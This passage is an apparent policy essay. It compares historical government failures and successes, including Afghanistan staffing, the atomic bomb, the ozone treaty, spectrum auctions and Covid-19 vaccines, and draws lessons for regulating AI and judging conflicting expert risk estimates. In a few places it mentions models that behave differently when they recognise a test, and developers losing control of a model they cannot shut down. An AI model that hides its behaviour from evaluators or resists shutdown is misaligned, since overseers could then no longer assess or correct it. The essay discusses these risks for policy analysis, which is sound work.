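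Tours in Afghanistan typically lasted less than a year for both civilians and soldiers, and the inspector general compared the loss of knowledge to an annual lobotomy. In 2013, new arrivals at the command that equipped Afghan forces asked for $195.2 million worth of cargo trucks, not knowing that the White House had already approved an identical request from their predecessors. They bought the trucks, although the Afghans did not need them.

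The US government found money for Afghanistan much more easily than it found people. In 2009 the military thought it needed 635 teams to train the Afghan police, but it had enough staff for only 90. Some of the advisers were helicopter pilots, and some watched television shows such as *Cops* to learn about policing. The next year the State Department told USAID to double the budget of a farming programme, which meant spending $300 million in two provinces in one year. USAID objected that it could not monitor so much spending and that much of it would be wasted, but the State Department insisted.

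US officials knew about these staffing problems before the war began. After troubled missions in Panama, Somalia and Haiti, President Clinton issued a directive in 1997 to make departments plan such missions together. SIGAR found no evidence that anyone used this planning process early in the Afghan war. President Bush tried again in 2005 by creating the post of coordinator at the State Department, but the coordinator got neither clear authority over other departments nor enough money.

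Earlier lessons had disappeared. After Vietnam, the Army disbanded most of its active-duty civil affairs units, which work with local governments and populations, and USAID's worldwide staff eventually shrank by 83%. General Jack Keane, a former Army vice chief of staff, said the Army had "purged" everything to do with that kind of war because it was how the United States had lost. In later testimony, SIGAR still described US agencies as "woefully unprepared" for another such mission, but the agencies had begun some reforms in 2018, and officials had since asked SIGAR for advice on carrying out a new law on fragile states.

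### Why do the errors persist?

Van Evera (2002), in *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas*, argues that governments keep bad ideas because they evaluate themselves poorly. He builds on the work of Aaron Wildavsky, co-author of the Oakland study. An honest evaluation may show that a programme should change, which threatens the people who run it. They know what they could lose, and they usually have more influence than anyone who would gain from a better programme. So they punish the evaluators, withhold data from them, or commission more favourable studies.

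In 1941 a Japanese colonel returned from the United States with a report that American industry was vastly superior to Japan's, and the army's chief of staff burned it. In 1917 General Douglas Haig hid from the British cabinet that his intelligence staff had advised against his planned offensive at Passchendaele.

Officials can also avoid evaluation for a more respectable reason, which is to protect a good policy. An internal study might find a fixable flaw, and opponents might leak it to argue that the policy is hopeless, so a careful official never orders the study. Van Evera concludes that governments need dissent to make good policies, but that too much dissent prevents them from carrying those policies out.

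Most of Van Evera's examples fit the theory. An exception is George Marshall, an American general who bluntly criticised his superiors several times and was still promoted. Van Evera replies that Marshall's colleagues had expected him to lose his job, but that is weaker evidence than a dismissal would have been. The Pentagon also paid for Komer's study, and Congress gave the inspector general for Afghanistan wide powers. Governments evidently tolerate some criticism, especially from outside the agency concerned. But an evaluator can find an error without having the power to correct it. The inspector general had been at work for 13 years by 2021, and the annual turnover of staff continued throughout.

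Van Evera thinks private firms do somewhat better because competition destroys those that never examine themselves. This applies only partly to AI developers, because customers will soon abandon a model that writes bad code but may never notice that a model has dangerous aims.

Another political scientist, Richard Betts, argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is usually ambiguous, leaders often hear a correct estimate and reject it, and reforms lose their effect over time. The usual remedies also have drawbacks. For example, if analysts always report the worst case, they will raise so many false alarms that officials may stop listening.

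Suppose a government receives 100 alarming analyses, of which 10 are right. If it is cautious, it might act on four of the right ones and nine of the wrong ones. If it is readier to act, it might act on nine of the right ones and 36 of the wrong ones. The readier government deals with five more real dangers but takes 27 more needless actions. That is worth it only if missing a real danger is at least 5.4 times as bad as acting needlessly. Losing control over AI would easily be that much worse than a needless extra month of testing, but perhaps not that much worse than a needless war. To reduce both kinds of error, the government would have to get better at telling right analyses from wrong ones.

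Betts's argument implies that some warnings will fail, not that any particular one will. The United States could reorganise after Pearl Harbor and 11 September, but it would have no such chance after an irreversible loss of control over AI.

### Do these cases tell us anything about AI?

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary on AI policy, uses past failures to predict future ones. It divides them into dangers that nobody detected and dangers that governments knew about but did not act on in time. One example is the Morris worm, a program that stopped about 10% of the early internet in 1988, when no agency was watching for such programs. Another is the 2018 birth in China of the first gene-edited babies, after scientists had agreed that it was too soon but before any binding rule forbade it. In both cases, the authorities acted only afterwards.

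A list of failures cannot show how often governments fail. If a government handled 95 out of 100 warnings well, investigators would still have five failures to write about. The operations against al-Qaeda in the summer of 2001 may have prevented attacks on two or three American embassies, but few people remember them. In another success, an American spy plane found the Soviet missiles in Cuba in time for Kennedy to respond. Adding more failures to the list would not solve this problem. The five cases are also limited as comparisons with AI, since none comes close to meeting all six of MIRI's criteria for a good one.

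Hindsight also makes the failures look less excusable than they were. The 9/11 Commission knew this and quoted Roberta Wohlstetter's remark that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. Clarke testified that there had been at least tens of thousands of threat warnings, and that one about a suicide hijacking would have been hard to pick out. He admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had adopted it at once. The commissioners listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, but doubted that putting Mihdhar and his companion on a watchlist would have been enough to stop it.

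Another difference is that Japan, al-Qaeda and the Viet Cong were hiding from the United States, and Saddam had a record of misleading inspectors. AI researchers publish much of their work, and many of them have asked governments to pay attention, which should make their warnings easier to notice. But officials would still face some concealment, because companies keep their newest models secret for a while and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

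People close to these events also warned against learning too much from them. In *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (1968), Albert Wohlstetter suggested that the worst disaster of Vietnam might be its "lessons". The political scientist Samuel Huntington thought the war was so unusual that it might offer none.

The evidence about staffing and spending holds up best against these objections. Officials could see that advisers left after a year, or that there were 90 police teams instead of 635, without having to see through an enemy's deception. They complained about these problems at the time, so hindsight doesn't explain the evidence either. The same problems appeared in two wars more than 30 years apart, despite enormous budgets and the attention of several presidents. This doesn't establish how often governments fail, but it does show that money and attention at the top are not enough to prevent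 such failures.

An office that tests AI models could have similar problems. If its staff came mostly from cybersecurity, it might test thoroughly for hacking but hardly at all for hidden aims, which they would not know how to test for. If its best testers left for AI companies after a year, their successors would have to relearn which results to distrust. Higher pay might keep some of them, but the office would also need to record why it had passed earlier models and start training testers before it had a dangerous model to test.

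## When have governments acted correctly on an advanced theory?

In 2022 Daniel Kokotajlo asked for the best examples of governments handling hard problems well. Strong candidates include the atomic bomb, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, the American auctions of radio spectrum and the Covid-19 vaccines. A list of successes cannot show how often governments succeed, but it can help to show what success depends on. The vaccines allow a useful comparison, because the same government failed at testing for the virus.

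### The atomic bomb

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a memorandum telling the British government that an atomic bomb was possible. About 0.7% of natural uranium is a lighter form, uranium-235. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 atom, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms. In a small lump of uranium-235 most of the neutrons escape, but above a critical size enough of them split other atoms for the reaction to grow uncontrollably.

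Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, considered the physics well established except for the critical size, which they estimated at 600 grams. They urged the government to separate a little uranium-235 to check the estimate. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times as much. The error made a bomb look much easier to build than it was, but their main conclusion still held because an aircraft can carry 46 kilograms of uranium.

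The memorandum reached Henry Tizard, who led a government committee on the science of air warfare. He had the physicist George Thomson set up a group to investigate. Frisch and Peierls could not join it because they were refugees, so Thomson made them consultants. In July 1941 the group, codenamed MAUD, estimated that ten kilograms would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*.

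The United States had started earlier but done less. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, and its first report, on 1 November, mentioned a bomb. The committee received its first funding, $6,000, in February 1940, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account by the physicist Henry Smyth. By November 1941 the government had approved 16 uranium projects costing about $300,000 in total, while one radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

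Some of this caution was reasonable, since Enrico Fermi, a leading expert on chain reactions, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. But some of it was neglect. In August 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded to the MAUD group's reports. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, he discovered that Lyman Briggs, the chair of the Uranium Committee, had put them in his safe.

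Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office and reported directly to Roosevelt, got the government to act. He had already received two reviews from the National Academy of Sciences, and both disappointed him because they promised nothing useful soon. The British report gave him a specific plan from scientists whom Washington respected. He took it to Roosevelt without waiting for a third review, whose reviewers had not seen the British report but came to much the same conclusion.

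| Date | What happened | Months since the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | The MAUD report reaches Bush | 16 |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt tells Bush to hurry, but only with research | 19 |
| January 1942 | Roosevelt gives tentative approval | 22 |
| December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants | 33 |
| July 1945 | The first bomb explodes in a test | 64 |

Getting from the theory to a full effort therefore took slightly longer than getting from there to a working bomb. The first of the two Academy reviews that disappointed Bush said a bomb could not be ready before 1945. That was a better forecast than the MAUD group's two years, but the MAUD group's optimistic forecast persuaded the government to act.

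The MAUD group was also wrong about how to make the bomb. It recommended separating uranium-235 by a single method, gaseous diffusion, and dismissed plutonium, an artificial element that can also fuel a bomb. American advisers could not tell which method would work best, so in May 1942 they recommended pursuing four at once. Only one of the four had to work, whereas in Oakland every office had to agree. If each method had an independent 40% chance of working, at least one would work with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%.

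Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge in September 1942, told scientists that even wrong decisions were better than no decisions. He skipped the small pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first, and the Department of Energy (2010) describes the setbacks that resulted. In December 1943 he had to shut down the first large separation unit because its magnet coils were shorting out. The gaseous diffusion plant still had no usable barrier, the membrane meant to separate the uranium. In July 1944 the designers gave up on a simple plutonium bomb because the reactors' plutonium would have set it off too early.

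Groves got some help from a method that the Uranium Committee had dismissed in 1940. A Navy scientist had kept working on it, but Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the project. Groves's information about the Navy's work was out of date until Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory, wrote to him about it in April 1944.

Groves could survive these failures because he had several methods, plenty of money and the president's support. Secrecy also let him ignore peacetime politics, which an agency regulating private companies could not do. The government was right only about the physics. Much of the urgency came from fear of a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one and surrendered two months before the test.

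### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

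ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom free again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer.

Scientists could check parts of the theory before anyone had observed ozone loss. Within a few years, balloon instruments had found CFCs and chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans, which was fairly easy because other propellants were cheap. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators, foam and electronics cleaning was harder.

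Then action slowed. Estimates of the eventual ozone loss kept changing, and American scientific reviews put it at about 16% in 1979 but only 2–4% in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring, which no model had predicted.

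Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after the hypothesis was published. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so the negotiators were acting largely on the theory. The first results of the flights that did most to settle the question came out two weeks after the signing.

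Opposition within the American government could have stopped the treaty. In the spring of 1987 some officials wanted to weaken the US position, and the interior secretary reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses instead. President Reagan, who had had skin cancer, backed the treaty.

By then DuPont supported international limits too. American producers expected more rules at home, and a treaty would also bind their foreign competitors. Limits on cheap CFCs would create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to sell. In 1988, as the evidence grew stronger, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

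Halving CFC use would not have been enough to save the ozone layer. But the Montreal Protocol required regular scientific reviews and let members tighten the limits without ratifying a new agreement. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs. Monitoring continued, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

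### Radio spectrum auctions

The United States used to give radio licences away. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) compared applicants in hearings that could take years, and in the 1980s it began awarding mobile phone licences by lottery. The lotteries drew hundreds of thousands of applications, many from speculators who planned to resell the licences to phone companies (Milgrom 2004, *Putting Auction Theory to Work*). In 1993 Congress told the FCC, which had never held an auction, to start auctioning licences by July 1994.

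Auction theory uses game theory to work out how an auction's rules affect what sensible bidders do. One result is the winner's curse. If several companies estimate what a licence is worth, the one with the highest estimate tends to win, and it has probably overestimated. Companies bid cautiously if they know this. Phone licences also affect each other's value, since a company may want Chicago only if it can get Detroit too. If the FCC sold the licences one at a time, bidders would have to guess the prices of the later ones.

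The economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson proposed selling all the licences at the same time over many rounds, and Preston McAfee proposed something similar. After each round, bidders would see the highest bid for each licence and could raise it or switch to a cheaper licence. Bidders might wait to see what others did, so Milgrom added an activity rule, under which a company that had been bidding for ten licences couldn't start bidding for eleven late in the auction.

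Evan Kwerel, the FCC economist in charge, was free to consider unfamiliar designs because nobody in the agency or the industry had a settled view on how to run an auction. Phone companies hired professors to argue for different rules, and the FCC hired John McMillan, another economist, to help it judge the proposals. Reed Hundt, the FCC's chairman, asked his economists whether they would choose this design over any other. He also asked the people who would run the auction whether it could work in the time available. The first sale, in July 1994, raised $617 million. By 2014 FCC auctions had raised almost $121 billion, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings.

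New Zealand had used auction theory earlier, with embarrassing results. A 1989 law let the government sell rights to use spectrum but did not specify how, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*. Officials chose sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. In theory, this encourages people to bid what a licence is worth to them. But the government set no minimum price, and some licences attracted little competition. One company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. A student bid NZ$1 for a television licence in a small city and paid nothing because no one else bid. The sales raised about NZ$36 million, against a forecast of around NZ$240 million.

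The design was better than the gap between NZ$100,000 and NZ$6 makes it look, because winners would have bid less if they had had to pay their own bids. Under simple assumptions, the two payment rules raise the same amount on average. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that New Zealand's prices for mobile phone licences were very similar to American ones after he adjusted for demographic differences. A minimum price would have prevented the most embarrassing results, and selling the licences over several rounds would have helped companies that wanted combinations of them.

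Milgrom (2020) warned in his Nobel lecture, *Auction Research Evolving*, that auction theorems rely on unrealistic assumptions, so designers have to adapt them to each market. The FCC learned this from its own auctions. To help small businesses, it let them pay in instalments. One of them, NextWave, won licences for about $4.7 billion in 1996 but then went bankrupt, and the legal fight over the licences lasted until 2003. Other bidders used the last digits of their bids to tell rivals which licences to leave alone. The FCC stopped offering instalments and restricted which amounts companies could bid. It could fix such mistakes because it had more auctions to run.

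### Vaccines and tests in 2020

On 10 January 2020 scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19. Within three days the National Institutes of Health and the company Moderna had settled on the design of a vaccine. It would use messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein, to get the body's cells to produce the virus's spike protein so that the immune system could learn to recognise it. No regulator had approved a vaccine of this kind, but scientists had spent years working on the spike proteins of related viruses. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

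In May the government set up Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort by the health and defence departments. It backed six main vaccines based on three technologies, and paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If one failed, the government would lose the money it had spent on it, but the others would not be delayed. Pfizer developed its vaccine without federal research money, but it had a government order worth almost $2 billion if it succeeded. Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December, after trials with tens of thousands of volunteers found both to be about 95% effective. Some of the others had setbacks, and AstraZeneca's never received authorisation in the United States.

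Vaccinating people went less well at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than three million had received a first dose by then. Warp Speed could deliver vials to the states, but state and local health departments had to organise most of the injections, and many were short of money and staff.

Testing relied on much older science. For decades, laboratories had used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies genetic material until a machine can detect it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test and began sending it to public laboratories in early February. Many soon found that it gave unreliable results, even on samples that contained no virus. The CDC later blamed contamination for one fault and a design error for another.

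University and hospital laboratories could have made their own tests, but the emergency declaration now required them to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One virologist in Seattle emailed an application and learned that he also had to send a copy by post. The FDA relaxed its rules on 29 February, more than three weeks after the CDC had begun shipping its kits. By then American laboratories had run only a few thousand tests, while South Korea was running thousands every day.

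So the United States did better at the task with the newer and harder science. This supports Kokotajlo's point that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. The vaccine programme had six chances to produce a working vaccine, whereas the country depended on one test for several weeks.

### What made the difference?

| Case | Could anyone test the theory early? | Did experts have authority? | Was one body responsible? | Did powerful interests gain? | Could errors be corrected? |
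|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Partly, with small samples and a trial reactor | Yes, especially after 1941 | Yes, from late 1942 | Yes, the military gained a weapon | Yes, by switching methods |
| Ozone | Partly, by measuring the stratosphere | They advised governments | No, many countries had to agree | Yes, once substitutes looked profitable | Yes, by tightening the treaty |
| US spectrum auctions | Yes, in experiments and early sales | Yes, inside the FCC | Yes | Yes, phone companies and the Treasury | Yes, before the next auction |
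| Covid-19 vaccines | Yes, in trials | Yes | Yes, from May 2020 | Yes, drug companies had orders | Yes, by relying on other vaccines |
| Early Covid-19 tests | Yes, within days | Yes | Largely, the CDC | Some laboratories would have | Yes, but too slowly |

Having experts in authority and a single responsible body was not enough. The CDC had both, and Briggs, who kept the MAUD reports in his safe, was a physicist. The ozone treaty succeeded without a single body in charge. Putting one agency in charge settles whose job something is, but its mistakes can then stop everyone else. The tests might have gone better if the CDC had kept its role and other laboratories had been free to work independently.

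How quickly officials corrected their errors, relative to how quickly the problem was growing, mattered more. Between the ozone hypothesis in 1974 and the treaty in 1987, the amounts of the two main CFCs in the air a little more than doubled. If Covid-19 infections doubled every four days, they would multiply by 64 in 24 days, roughly the time between the first CDC test shipments and the FDA's change of rules. Three weeks without a reliable test therefore did serious damage, whereas the ozone problem was still manageable after thirteen years of argument.

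Early testing is moderately useful for theories of AI risk. Researchers can test parts of a theory about loss of control on current models, much as Frisch and Peierls wanted to check the critical size with a little uranium. But what works on a small scale may fail on a large one, as Groves learned when he skipped the pilot plants. Groves could shut the machine down and have its coils cleaned, but a developer that lost control of a powerful model might be unable to shut it down and fix it.

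Giving authority over AI to one official, such as the Commerce Secretary under the SAFE AI Act, would make it clear who is responsible. Having several independent organisations do the testing, as the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts propose, would make one faulty test less likely to mislead everyone. But a developer that could choose its tester might pick the most lenient. Suppose three testers each have an independent 20% chance of missing a danger. If the developer picks one tester in advance and needs to pass only that test, the danger gets through 20% of the time. If the developer needs to pass all three, the danger gets through 0.8% of the time. The benefit of requiring all three would be much smaller if the testers all made the same mistake, for example because the model detected every test.

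### Is restraint harder than building?

Ozone is the only one of these successes in which governments restrained a technology that companies were already selling. In the others, they were creating something. When six companies are trying to make a vaccine, one success may be enough, but stopping a dangerous product may require every company that makes it to comply. If ten companies each have an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that they all do is only about 35%.

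Protecting the ozone layer didn't require perfect compliance. If one of ten equal producers had ignored the treaty, the others could still have cut total emissions by 90% and greatly reduced the damage. The new emissions from China were harmful, but other countries had time to notice and respond. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, nine careful developers could not make up for a careless one. Partial compliance would do more good against AI risks that grow gradually with the number of unsafe systems.

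Anders Sandberg's rule that governments can easily ban only what few people want is a serious objection to using the ozone case as a model for AI. In the discussion of So8res's post, Kaj Sotala recalled that Sandberg had counted CFCs among the easy cases, along with chemical weapons and human cloning, because manufacturers could replace CFCs with equally good alternatives. Lawrence Chan thought AI was harder to restrain than many military technologies that governments had failed to ban, because it is more useful and makes money instead of costing money to maintain.

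That is probably right about AI, but it makes the ozone case look easier than it did at the time. In 1987 companies had no ready replacement for CFCs in several important uses, and DuPont had done little for years to find one. The treaty gave companies a reason to develop substitutes. People wanted what CFCs provided, such as cold food and air conditioning, but they did not care which gas provided it.

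It matters whether a dangerous AI model has a substitute. If developers could make an equally useful and much safer model at 5% higher cost, a rule requiring the safer version would be a lot like the Montreal Protocol. Companies that were good at safety might support it, as DuPont supported limits on CFCs. But if a model is dangerous because of what it can do, a safer version would have to do less, which would make it less useful to customers. Requiring that version would be more like banning refrigeration than banning CFCs, and a company that expected to lose its best product would have little reason to support the rule.

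Governments can also help with AI risk by developing better tests, stronger computer security and methods for controlling models. They could fund several approaches at once and tolerate some failures, as Warp Speed did. This would make safer substitutes more likely, though it would not restrain a developer that refused to use the results.

A government that believes a warning about a dangerous technology may also decide to build it. Frisch and Peierls thought that an atomic bomb would kill so many civilians that it might be "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". But Germany might have been working on one, and they could think of no better defence than threatening to use a similar bomb in return. They therefore advised Britain to start production as soon as possible. Officials who believed that a rival was close to a dangerous AI system could easily reason the same way.

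## Can officials tell which experts to trust, and do they use the evidence?

President Roosevelt could not check how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. He relied on Vannevar Bush, who relied on British physicists. By late 1941, most of the physicists who had studied the question agreed. Officials can't check warnings about AI either, and AI experts still disagree.

### The novice and the experts

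In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He assumed the novice has no time to become an expert, and looked for other evidence the novice could use: how the experts argue, their credentials, whether other experts agree with them, their interests and their track records.

A novice who can't follow the arguments can still learn something from watching experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned that quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because people can practise them. A chief executive who testifies to Congress every few months will sound fluent whether or not he is right.

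Officials can use credentials to rule out many people, but credentials don't help much when the top experts disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Hinton's is 10–20%, Bengio's is 20% and LeCun's is below 0.01%, at least a thousand times lower than Hinton's. Hinton has since won a Nobel prize, which optimists in 2013 had suggested leaders could use as a sign of quality, but LeCun is hardly less qualified to speak about neural networks. It also takes some expertise to know which credentials count. Whether people could lose control of AI depends partly on computer security and how companies behave, and a prize for work on neural networks isn't evidence of expertise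 in either.

Counting experts can mislead as well. Say an official thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then hears it from an expert who would believe it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The official should now think it 67% likely. A second expert of the same quality who reached the same view independently raises that to 80%. But a second expert who simply repeats whatever the first one believes adds nothing, and neither would a hundred more. Goldman's condition for a second expert Y to add anything to a first expert X, on some hypothesis H, is:

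P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A second expert's agreement can add evidence even if that expert didn't work alone. It is enough that they check the first expert's reasons and would sometimes catch a mistake. The case that Iraq had biological weapons looked stronger than it was because much of it came from one defector rather than from independent sources.

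The philosopher David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can be evidence if they chose their leader well. If most young researchers could have studied with anyone and picked the same teacher, a novice can learn something about the teacher from their choice, even if they now repeat everything he says. An official would still have to find out why they picked him.

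*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) provides an extreme example of agreement that may not be independent. Researchers asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question about human extinction, and almost all of the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, so an official should not count their answers as 241 independent opinions.

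### How far do the experts disagree?

Human experts give very different answers depending on whom researchers ask and how. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5%, while a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. For that paper, a different team put an adapted version of the question to the audience of an event at Harvard, whose median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who go to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and researchers who choose to answer a long survey about it may be too.

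Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that asking researchers about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked an open question instead. In mid-2024 they emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the researchers who named their greatest worry, 11% named malicious use, the most common answer, while 4% named alignment and control and only 3% named existential risk.

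The two surveys are compatible. Somebody can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fake news, because it is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues showed that extinction isn't the foremost concern of most AI researchers, which is useful to an official who has heard mainly from those most concerned about it. But they deliberately didn't ask how likely researchers thought it was. The answers also come from 4% of the people they wrote to, and from two years before the incidents of 2026.

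Newer panels ask more exact questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous reasons and could reconsider their answers. They thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026.

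| Who answered | What they were estimating | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time | 5% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2030, if progress is rapid | 1% (median) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same by 2100, if progress by 2030 is rapid | 10% (median) |
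| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% (median) |

Most of the apparent disagreement between the second and third rows could come from their definitions. For Saeri and colleagues, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, about five times what Americans reported losing to cybercrime in 2025. They admit that these thresholds may not be equivalent. An official who reads only that experts see a 20% chance of catastrophe might picture something much worse than many of the experts did.

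Organisers can misread such numbers too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported the answers to one question as ordinary probabilities of rapid AI progress, but the question had asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress. Readers noticed the error, and the institute corrected its wording.

Experts still disagree after allowing for differences in definitions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. More reliable signs of expertise could help an official only with the first half, because even the best expert on the panel would give a wide range of possibilities.

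### Whose interests are at stake?

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An official who knew nothing about cancer could reasonably trust the nonprofit-funded studies more.

AI companies also have an interest in what people believe about their products. A company might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate what its models can do, dangers included, to impress investors. People who study AI risk for a living have interests too. Goldman points out that a whole field may overstate its evidence to attract funding, and that outsiders will find this especially hard to detect because everyone in the field has the same reason to do it.

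Experts' forecasts of AI progress seem to depend less on where they work than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute made 408 comparisons between the forecasts of the four groups of LEAP experts and found statistically significant differences in 32, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for the five leading companies that the institute named, so this is little evidence about those companies' own staff. The companies' chief executives did differ from the panel. In January 2025, for example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, while the typical expert on the panel expected much less.

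Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that the companies also hold most of the evidence. This matters most in a crisis, when officials may have only a developer's own assessment to go on. A dispute about the speed of AI progress illustrates the problem. IFP, a Washington think tank, reported in 2026 that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models improving faster than the earlier trend, while the independent research group Epoch AI had found no speed-up by August. In November the evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. After seeing internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

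That supported the company's account. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought the evidence could help other developers speed up. An official who read the published version would still have to rely on trust, although trusting METR is better than trusting Anthropic because METR doesn't sell AI models.

### How have the forecasts fared?

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it happens. If the same people keep getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that they have expertise.

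The largest early test of forecasts about AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people made forecasts. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting political events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Across all subjects, including energy and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

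Newer forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the longest software task that a model would be able to finish 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours.

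Another question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert and the median superforecaster each put the chance at about 20% by 2030. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, gave 40%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that his number was influenced most by a remark from Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland described the job as being "a bullshit filter, essentially". He had to decide whether Hassabis meant it or was exaggerating, which is an example of Goldman's problem.

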